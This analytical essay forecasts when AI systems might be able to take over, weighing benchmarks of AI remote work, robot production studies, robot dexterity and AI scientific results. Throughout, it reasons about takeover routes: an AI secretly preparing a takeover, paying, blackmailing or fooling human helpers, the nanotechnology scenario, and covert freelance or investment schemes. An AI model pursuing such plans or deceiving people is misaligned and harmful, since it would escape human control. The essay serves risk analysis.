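METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued until models reached month-long tasks, they might still be unable to do a remote worker's job.

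The RLI results are a good reason not to judge how hard remote work is for AI by task length alone. The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken professionals, and found that success rates did not fall as the projects got longer. AI agents can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail to transcribe music that a professional could write down quickly. Longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI within programming, where METR does most of its measuring, but across remote work as a whole, the kind of task matters more than its length.

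METR's more recent *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up likely comes from AI helping with the research. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports that coding agents at OpenAI now put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

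If the pace of progress doubled, advances that a forecaster expected to take four years would take two, or less if the pace kept rising. However, METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which models already do best. Faster research would produce a competent remote worker sooner only if it also improved the judgement that Epoch found lacking.

An average score also doesn't show whether a model can do the same task reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary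 benchmarks hide a model's worst performance because they measure its best.

Small error rates add up in long projects. If each step has a 97% chance of going right and nobody catches the mistakes, a project with 20 steps has a 54% chance of finishing without one. Agents catch many of their mistakes, and people make mistakes too. But sending an email to the wrong person, which an office worker can usually fix with an apology, might expose an AI system that is secretly preparing a takeover. Having a second copy of the system check the work would help less than having a different person check it, since both copies may miss the same mistakes.

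### When forecasters expect it

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave one of the earliest dates. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg defines minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an artificial agent that can at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. That is a lower standard than the competent remote worker, who has to match skilled people at jobs a typical person can't do, such as drafting a merger agreement or designing a bridge.

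Scott Alexander sets a higher standard, AI that can do 90% of jobs, and his median of 2034 is at least six years later. Some of that difference is probably disagreement about the pace of progress, but some of it comes from the definitions. An AI that can do most tasks in every job may still be unable to do any whole job if each job includes a task it gets wrong.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. But he points out that his definition leaves out dealing with other people, as well as most jobs, since using a computer is only one of many tasks in them.

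Epoch's Anson Ho tested AI on tasks from his own job, and it failed all of them. He predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. AI could fulfil that prediction by succeeding at just one task, and still be unable to replace him.

Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, the system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The forecast date therefore depends partly on robotics and can be misleading as a date for remote work.

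In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capability to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed at which people and organisations change will matter more. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, is consistent with this so far. Demand for freelance work is shifting, and clients are offering larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. Slow adoption by companies would delay a takeover less, though.

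Their other argument bears more directly on the remote worker. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. About a thousand agents running on Anthropic's newest model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, Hinchcliffe notes. But Fable 5.1, given plenty of examples of Epoch's style, made a chart too cluttered to read easily. Developers can train a model on millions of problems when a computer marks the answers, but it is harder to train good taste or sound planning this way. A takeover would be an extremely open-ended project, with no checkable answers and few chances to practise.

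The RLI is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Its projects have no answer key either, and an AI judge could not grade them properly, yet the best score rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months. AI performance on open-ended work seems to have started lower but may be improving almost as fast. Legg's date looks plausible for an AI that can do most clearly described projects. A date around 2030 seems more likely for one that can hold nearly any skilled job, though the evidence does not rule out 2028 or Alexander's 2034.

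### What AI can do by December 2026

AI systems can already operate a computer well. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld, a test of using ordinary software through the screen. They can also do a large share of clearly described work in programming, finance and law. If a takeover needed only these skills, the need for an AI remote worker would no longer hold it back.

AI models can't yet do "nearly any job". Even the best agent fails more than half of the RLI's projects, and no model has met Epoch's standard for an employee. Models also don't yet meet the definition's requirement of working "over weeks and without close help", although they have made progress on it. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can run ambiguous engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents. But that is still short of weeks, and engineering is the field in which an agent can most easily test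 whether its work is right.

AI's ability to manage people is the least certain part. The RLI excludes this kind of work, AutomationBench doesn't score what the agent writes in reply, and METR's tasks are mostly software. An AI system that relied on human helpers would need this skill more than almost any other, and it could be much better or much worse at managing people than its scores for office work suggest.

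## Epoch AI's robot production study and forecasts of general-purpose robots

An AI system that was bad at managing people would need robots to do its physical work. No existing robot can do most of the manual tasks that people do. Forecasts often don't clearly distinguish between when a robot will first be able to do them and when there will be enough such robots to matter, though these dates could be years apart.

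The number of robots an AI system needs depends on what they are for. A secret base like Karnofsky's AI headquarters might need only a few thousand, which existing factories could make in a few months. Keeping power stations and chip factories running in a world without people would take far more. If an AI system needs only a few robots, the main obstacle is the robots' abilities, but if it needs millions, it also has to wait for factories to make them.

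### Robot production in 2025

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They also made 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

Humanoid production has been doubling every six months. If that continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider the trend a poor guide. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work, and that demand is limited. Four-legged robots are a better guide, since companies buy them for inspection and security. Their production doubles every ten months. Production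 of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, doubles about every eight years.

Bank of America also expects growth in humanoid production to slow, though from a higher starting point. The bank forecasts shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million a year by 2030 (Fortune, 2026), which works out to a doubling about every 13 months.

### What a rush to build robots could achieve

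These trends could change suddenly if robots became good enough to replace manual workers. To estimate how fast production could then grow, Denain and Rivière looked at how production of complicated goods grew when wars suddenly increased demand. US fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Yearly growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high after demand jumped as before.

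They apply this to a scenario in which demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. By then they assume that factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year and that production is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Three years of faster growth would give

200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million a year

at the low end and

200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million a year

at the high end, which they round to 10–30 million.

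The result is very sensitive to the growth factor, because the calculation cubes it. Some of the historical cases are less encouraging. Annual growth in production of the small drones used in Ukraine rose only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold, and the US took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and heavy government funding. A wartime government can order a car company to make tanks, which robot buyers can't do. But the market for a machine that replaces manual workers could be far larger than the market for tanks.

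Denain and Rivière also looked at what robot makers would need, starting with new factories. They think six to nine months is realistic for building a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. In most Western countries, a new factory would take two years or more, though converting an existing US car plant might take only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

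An AI system that waited for robots would therefore still depend on people, at least at first. Building and running the factories to make millions of robots would take something like 100,000 people. The AI system wouldn't have to hire them, because robot companies would do that for their own reasons. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* similarly predicts that people will do physical work under AI direction before robot factories can run by themselves.

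The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million of one type, planetary reducers, each year, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six. That limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every planetary reducer goes into a humanoid. The supply of a second type sets the same limit. Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other manufacturers copied that design, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

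This limit should rise fairly quickly. Reducers have to be accurate to micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms that chips do, and Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect supply to at least quadruple by 2030 without any surge in demand, and think a surge could raise it 10- to 30-fold. On Metaculus, a group of 11 forecasters expects Chinese companies to be making 67.3% of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030.

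After allowing for factories and parts, Denain and Rivière lower their estimate. They think production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably simpler hands. These are yearly rates, so the total number of robots would be somewhat different. If production grew smoothly from 200,000 a year to 7.5 million over the three years, manufacturers would make about 6 million humanoids in that time. They would make fewer if most of 2028 went into building factories, as Denain and Rivière expect.

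Epoch AI also assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion, and it leaves out robots that help build more robots. Its estimate is therefore too slow for a world that already has competent AI remote workers, which could design production lines, find suppliers and train new staff. It better fits a world in which robots become capable before AI can do most office jobs.

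### Two faster estimates

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd gets a much higher number from the weight of the cars made each year. Car companies make about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. If they could switch half of that capacity to robots weighing 80 kg, they could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years.

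But weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Making a billion humanoids a year would require 6 billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times what the world makes now. Todd warns that some component, such as a sensor, might be the bottleneck. He calculates that if car factories can't be used and production only doubles each year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. But he guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in history.

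*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts instead from an AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, which is close to a competent remote worker. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work and it reinvested all its output. He finds that its physical output would double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

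The speed comes from reinvestment more than from new technology. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in them. An economy that can manufacture its own workers could staff them. Binder finds that such an economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half of its output.

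This growth rate applies to an economy that is already fully automated, so it is little help in predicting when robots will become numerous. Binder's account of the transition is more useful. He expects overall production to take several years to double, because robots and the machine tools needed to make them are initially scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, and factories might employ more people than before during the boom.

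| Estimate | Robots a year | When | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 1.2 million humanoids | 2030 | No sudden surge in demand |
| Denain and Rivière, "clearly achievable" | 1.5–3 million humanoids | End of 2030 | Demand surges at the end of 2027 |
| Denain and Rivière, plausible | 5–10 million humanoids | End of 2030 | Reducer supply also grows very fast |
| Binder | Tens of millions | A few years after the AI arrives | AI can do people's cognitive work |
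| Todd | About 1 billion | Perhaps under five years after robots can do many manual jobs | Car factories switch to robots |

Some work may resist automation, but Binder thinks this would slow growth less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of people. This is a good argument about growth, but the robot economy would still depend on human workers until somebody automated the last tasks, and those workers could stop it by refusing to do them.

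A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave little indication of how likely it was. One reason for doubt is that governments might ban the robots. Binder argues that a ban would have to cover every country to prevent the explosion. He expects at least one country to allow the robots, because doing so would make it much richer than its neighbours within a few years.

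### What robots can do without a human operator

None of these is an estimate of when robots will be good enough to set off the surge. In February 2026, the same two Epoch researchers graded robots on a range of everyday tasks in *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). They found that robots could already deliver food and inspect underwater cables, but most tasks involving hands were still confined to laboratories.

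| Task | Grade in February 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | In commercial use | More than 99% reliable, according to roboticists |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | 95% accuracy, four times slower than a worker |
| Folding basic laundry | Works in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items like jeans |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in the lab | No robot had tried the whole task |
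| Assembling unfamiliar IKEA furniture | Early research | In the closest attempt, a person did the screwing |

Robots do best in places that their owners can arrange around them. Amazon's Vulcan picks and stows warehouse items at close to human speed, but it is a fixed arm that works in an area without people and calls for help when it gets stuck. Rivière and Denain say the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, for instance, showed a robot opening a lockbox and a door with keys, but didn't show that it could open any other lock. The company has had more success with laundry, where one of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home.

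Robots typically work three to ten times more slowly than people, but this matters less because they can work 20 hours a day. One robot therefore does between a third of a full-time employee's work and slightly more than all of it. Six million humanoids would replace roughly 2 to 7 million of the billions of people who do physical work. Companies would probably still buy slow robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. At a third to a tenth of human speed, it would take 18 to 60 weeks, or somewhat longer with electricity and repairs included.

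Later in 2026, *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* also found that robots had trouble with transfer. It tested several general-purpose robot control models on tasks they had not specifically trained for, and no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success fell below 20% when the object was covered or partly hidden, and to zero when it was inside a container, although the container test may have been too unlike the models' training to be informative. Models with quite different designs failed in similar ways, so switching to another model would not have helped much.

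*ManipScope* (2026) found that models' success rates varied widely by task. In 100 trials each, five of the models it tested grasped a mallet 79% to 95% of the time. Three of those five never managed to place a box of tea in a skillet, and the best succeeded 26% of the time, although a person who could grasp the mallet would have no trouble with this task.

These scores may understate what the best companies can do. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* tested Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and two earlier models, and the company announced a newer one in April 2026. Tests on physical robots are also still small. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, uses 18 real-world tasks with ten trials each. A robot that succeeds in eight of ten trials might have a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. *X2Real* (2026) reports that differences in robots and test rooms make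 results hard to reproduce elsewhere. Even so, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also finds that these models continue to struggle in ordinary surroundings, where the camera angle, table height and wording of instructions vary.

### Brooks on touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, thinks humanoids won't gain human dexterity from today's approach of training them mainly on videos of people working. He criticises companies such as Tesla and Figure for this approach in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. A video shows how a hand moves but not what it feels. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

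Brooks bases his argument on how machine learning succeeded in other fields. Engineers trained speech recognition, image labelling and language models on enormous amounts of data, but they first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, used techniques that telephone engineers had developed to preserve the parts of a voice that listeners need. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks therefore thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data and that more of it won't help.

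Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops matches, fumbles and takes about four times as long. Brooks uses this to show how much people rely on touch, but it also shows that a person can do a delicate task with very little feeling in the fingertips. A robot that took four times as long as a person would be within the range that Rivière and Denain consider commercially useful. But the woman had advantages over a robot, since she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and had spent her whole life learning to handle things by touch.

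Brooks wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, according to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had called it a "few-years-away problem". Both have commercial interests, because Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids. The Chinese battery maker CATL already uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. If that work is profitable, Brooks's ten-year prediction was wrong within months. His broader claim that humanoids won't soon match people at manual work in general could still be right, because CATL's robots do one job in a factory that can be arranged to suit them.

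An AI takeover would depend on some of the tasks that need touch. An AI system could do without a robot that lights matches, but it needs data centres, where somebody has to replace parts and push cables into sockets that are hard to see. This work is similar to the PC task that no robot had tried.

### When forecasters expect capable robots

The Metaculus question closest to the general-purpose robot milestone is about when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own. In December 2026 the estimate was August 2032, but only 16 people had made a forecast. The task is demanding because a building site changes every day and the robots can't rely on people for the awkward parts.

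Forecasters expect easier milestones sooner. As of June 2026, 19 forecasters on Metaculus's *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* estimated August 2030. A robot that can do this could still be useless on a building site, because computer parts are standardised and the work fits on a table.

Forecasters have become more optimistic about cheap robots. Metaculus's question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…* is about whether a robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000. The forecast rose from 41.9% in October 2025 to 74% by July 2026, with 112 people forecasting. The price is the easier condition to meet, because the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. The robot would also have to learn new tasks, but it wouldn't have to do most manual tasks as well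 as a person. A robot that learned to wipe tables by watching a video might qualify.

An older forecast for household robots is similar to the one for building a house. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus (2024) for a reliable general household robot was August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. The width of that range summarizes what forecasters know better than the median does. A robot that arrived in 2029 might come before the competent remote worker, but one that arrived in 2038 would probably come many years after it.

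In October 2025, forecasters in Metaculus's *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected companies to sell 3.47 million humanoids for housework before 2031. Factories were then making fewer than 20,000 humanoids of any kind each year, so the forecasters were already assuming something like a surge in demand. Forecasters also give an 80% chance that a company or country will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. A project of that size could produce the surge in Denain and Rivière's scenario even before robots were good enough to justify it.

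### Would a remote worker learn to operate robots?

Binder argues that the AI remote worker and the robot are nearly the same invention: "An AI system that can do every remote job can also operate a robot." Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require an understanding of space and of how objects behave. Some remote work also requires quick reactions and the ability to keep learning. He thinks an AI with all these skills would need only a suitable machine to control.

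Machines can do skilled physical work when people control them. People have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots today. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but because they couldn't see or think, somebody had to program every movement in advance. An AI that could do both might make many of the arms already in factories far more useful, without any new humanoids.

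Epoch's findings about transfer support Binder's argument. If robots are limited mainly by their inability to cope with an unfamiliar lock or kitchen, an AI that adapts to unfamiliar jobs should help a great deal. It could look at the lock, work out why the last attempt failed and try something else. Large models are too slow to control each small movement, but companies already pair them with faster models that do.

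The weak point in Binder's argument is that it only covers an AI able to do every remote job. As the previous section described, AI systems were much better at paperwork than at work that depends on looking carefully at images and 3D models, which is the skill robots need. To hire people, an AI system mainly needs to handle money, contracts and conversation. Binder could be right that an AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot, and there could still be several years in which AI systems could employ a builder but not guide a mechanical arm. During those years, human helpers would let AI systems do physical work that they otherwise couldn't.

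Sensors also limit what an AI can do with a robot. If a gripper can't feel whether a plug has gone in, even a more intelligent AI has to judge by sight, which may be impossible behind a rack of servers. Researchers can test how much software improvements could help by having skilled people operate the same robots by remote control, as Chen and colleagues do for comparison in *RoboDojo*. If people succeed where the AI fails, the software is at fault, but if both fail, the robot needs better hardware, which an AI remote worker would have to design and get somebody to build.

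Engineers can avoid some of these problems by redesigning the work for robots. As Binder points out, a robot doesn't need fingers to hold a drill if the drill is bolted to its arm. A new factory can also use connectors designed for machines. This helps much less with existing power stations and data centres, which people built for human hands. AI systems that took control of the world in the near future would inherit those buildings and need either very good robots or human technicians to maintain them.

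If Binder is right and the hardware is adequate, an AI system that needed only a few thousand robots could have them within months of becoming a competent remote worker, so hiring people instead would bring a takeover forward very little. An AI system that needed millions of robots would have to wait for factories, which would take two or three years on Denain and Rivière's estimates and perhaps less with AI managers. It might take longer, since machines that work don't always spread quickly. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a robot company whose machines worked well but still weren't everywhere six years later, though the company had grown a great deal.

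## Superhuman science: does it still come after the remote worker?

An AI system might not need millions of robots if it could invent something that did their work better, as much of the early writing on AI takeover assumed it would. Forecasters who accept this argument base their takeover timelines on when superhuman science will arrive, which they have usually expected some years after AI can do ordinary office jobs. In 2026, though, AI systems produced major scientific results while still failing at many ordinary office tasks.

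### The person in the nanotechnology scenario

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and appears in a post called *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. In this version, an AI far more intelligent than any person works out how to design microscopic machinery and orders the components online from commercial laboratories, and somebody assembles them. The first crude machines build better ones, until the AI can make almost anything without factories or workers.

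The AI has no hands at the start, so the scenario includes one person it has "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into doing the physical step. Even the takeover story that relies most on exotic technology therefore depends on a human helper. In practice it would also depend on laboratory technicians and delivery drivers, all doing their normal jobs for a customer they never met.

This route needs only a handful of people, who already exist, so when it becomes possible depends on when AI reaches superhuman science. Hiring more helpers wouldn't make it possible any sooner.

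MIRI also wanted other routes, preferably ones using technology that scientists expected within 15 years. The post dates from about 2014, so that period ends around 2029. One reader suggested that an AI could run a very successful company. Another imagined it taking online freelance jobs under many names and investing the money in start-ups, whose founders would think it was a generous investor. These plans require an AI that can do remote work competently and many people to help it, but no new science.

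Other readers were sceptical. One doubted that an AI chief executive would control a company, since it could negotiate a merger but couldn't order the staff to do something monstrous. Another told a satirical story about an AI in 1920 that takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone, faster than any human clerk. In reality, everybody got calculators. Similarly, by the time an AI can design microscopic machinery, other people may have software that does the same, and may have used it to build defences.

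### Science before office work

If AI improved evenly at everything, it would match ordinary office workers before it outdid the best scientists. Scott Alexander's median guesses follow this order, with a four-year gap.

But AI has not improved evenly. Hong and colleagues point out that AI benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, where work is easiest to grade because a computer can check every step of a proof.

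On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that describes how the prime numbers are spread out. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths) says it was one of the biggest open problems in mathematics until AI solved it. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks logical steps. Alpöge published no version for people to read because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

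*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked the proof within a day. They confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Lean's mathematical library, then ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of those checkers have themselves been proven unable to accept a false proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran four checks and found no errors.

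Understanding the proof is taking longer. Within two days of the proof's release, Rubinstein (2026) had used several AI models to help him draft *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language. The guide still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet follow the whole argument, which is about as close to superhuman science as anything so far.

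Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, says that Alpöge's proof with Claude took months of repeated guidance from an expert. An AI system planning a takeover might have no such expert. Expert guidance clearly helps, but AI doesn't always need it. OpenAI's models produced hundreds of mathematical results in October, mostly from a single prompt each, and in some other cases people with no formal mathematical expertise have prompted AI agents to solve open problems.

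### Physics with and without a well-chosen question

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but physicists from neighbouring specialities would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of $2.33 each. It solved 46 without searching the web, so it must have memorised much of the literature. Several more of its answers seemed wrong at first, until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

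The researchers describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a slightly new case. Somebody had already decided what to calculate and made sure it had a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues think agents are much weaker at choosing an interesting question, or at switching to an easier one when the first proves too hard. They acknowledge that this opinion comes from experience and conversations, which they can't quantify.

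A second test does measure some of these abilities. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke et al., 2026) gave agents 56 projects that had taken physicists about 270 days on average. Each agent got a short brief, like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and had up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. To pass, it had to get the right results and meet every requirement that the physicist considered essential. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved 98% of the set problems, passed 23.2%.

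Physicists read all of GPT-6 Astra's attempts in one round of testing to find out why it failed. In 48% of the failures the reasoning was not rigorous enough, and in 34% the agent lacked an expert's sense of what mattered. Lack of knowledge was rarely the reason. Some agents checked their work with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the work, so they could not find the mistake.

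The pass rate probably understates how useful these agents would be to somebody who didn't care about publishing. Opus 5.5 got all the checked results right in 45.8% of its attempts, but many of those attempts failed on other requirements. The graders also wrongly failed nine of GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts. Passing even a quarter of such projects within ten hours is remarkable when the originals took months. That is still not research ability well beyond the best human experts. The agents also worked entirely on computers, and the physicists supplied any experimental data a project needed.

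### Protein designs in the laboratory

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported in November 2026 that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that normally requires specialised AI. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five target proteins. Specialised models then filled in the chemical sequences and chose which candidates to test. The biotechnology company Onava made 322 of the proteins, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets.

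The success rate varied a lot between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports 18 successes for one target and one for another. It also notes that attaching to the target is an early step. A useful drug must also avoid affecting other proteins, stay stable, have the right effect in the body and be safe, and each of these requires more tests.

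Specialised AI may still be better at this. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model. The comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target. GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from an existing protein. It redesigned parts of small antibodies, and 70% of 182 new versions attached to their target.

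| Scientific work | Best result in 2026 | What the AI did not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a famous conjecture | Riemann hypothesis proved | An expert guided it for months |
| Set calculations in theoretical physics | 49 of 50 correct | Physicists chose the questions |
| Whole physics projects | 27.4% passed | Physicists wrote the brief and supplied any experimental data |
| Designing small proteins that attach to a target | 35 of 322 worked | Specialised models helped, and a company did the laboratory work |

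Over the same months, even the best agent failed more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. At least for theory, then, the expected order was wrong, because AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably do a freelance designer's job. But superhuman science, as a milestone for takeover, also includes turning results into working technology, such as weapons, which a proof about prime numbers doesn't help build. Nothing in the table comes close to that. It makes more sense to date theory and technology separately, with theory arriving before the competent remote worker and technology quite possibly after.

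### Why technology takes longer than theory

Critics of the nanotechnology scenario argue that technology requires precise factories, suitable materials, repeated tests and skills that people learn only by doing the work, as well as intelligence. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. A few people hired online could not build a microscopic factory in a couple of months, however intelligent the AI that hired them. A weapon for a takeover would also have to work the first time, so even an AI with no concern for safety would have reason to test it thoroughly.

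The critics also share Trammell's doubt that more researchers bring proportionally faster progress. Scientists publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as about seventy years ago, with no obvious acceleration in discovery. In many fields, scientists are waiting for better instruments and data. An AI can learn the board game Go in a day by playing against itself, but it can't find out how a new material behaves by reasoning alone.

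A simple calculation shows how much this limits a fast thinker. Suppose a new technology takes *n* rounds of work, each with *d* months of design followed by *e* months in the laboratory:

time = *n* × (*d* + *e*)

With 20 rounds, two months of design and one month of experiments, the project takes 60 months. An AI that designed everything instantly would still need 20. It would be only three times as fast, even if it thought a million times faster than a person. (These numbers are invented.)

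A laboratory can test many designs at once, so a low success rate matters less than it may seem. If each design has a 10.9% chance of working, independently of the others, then testing 26 in one round gives a 95% chance that at least one will work. The delay comes from steps that depend on each other, as when nobody can design the second part until they have seen how the first behaves.

People who defend the scenario reply that a far more intelligent AI would need fewer rounds. It could start with a huge number of hypotheses that fit everything scientists already know, then choose the experiments that would rule out the most. Similarly, players who know a video game very well can finish it many times faster than good players, even without exploiting bugs. Simulations could replace some experiments, since physicists already know the laws that govern atoms and mainly struggle to compute their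 effects. The aeroplane and the aircraft carrier may also be poor guides, because some of those years presumably went on budgets and coordinating thousands of people.

Their best point is that the AI can choose which technology to pursue. It needs only one that gives it a decisive advantage and can be built quickly. If nine out of ten candidates need decades of experiments, the timeline depends on how long the tenth takes. Showing that one particular invention would take years is therefore not enough to show that all of them would.

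Today's AI systems offer little support for the reply. In the FrontierPhysics projects, agents sometimes failed to identify the main source of error in an experiment, or kept adjusting the wrong setting when something didn't work. An AI has to be good at diagnosing such problems to get by with fewer experiments. Simulation is also an uncertain substitute for experiments. An unreleased OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion on a computer-scored test of protein design, by 43.7% to 27.8%, but nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory. Onava made 322 proteins that software had picked as promising, and 287 of them did not attach to their targets.

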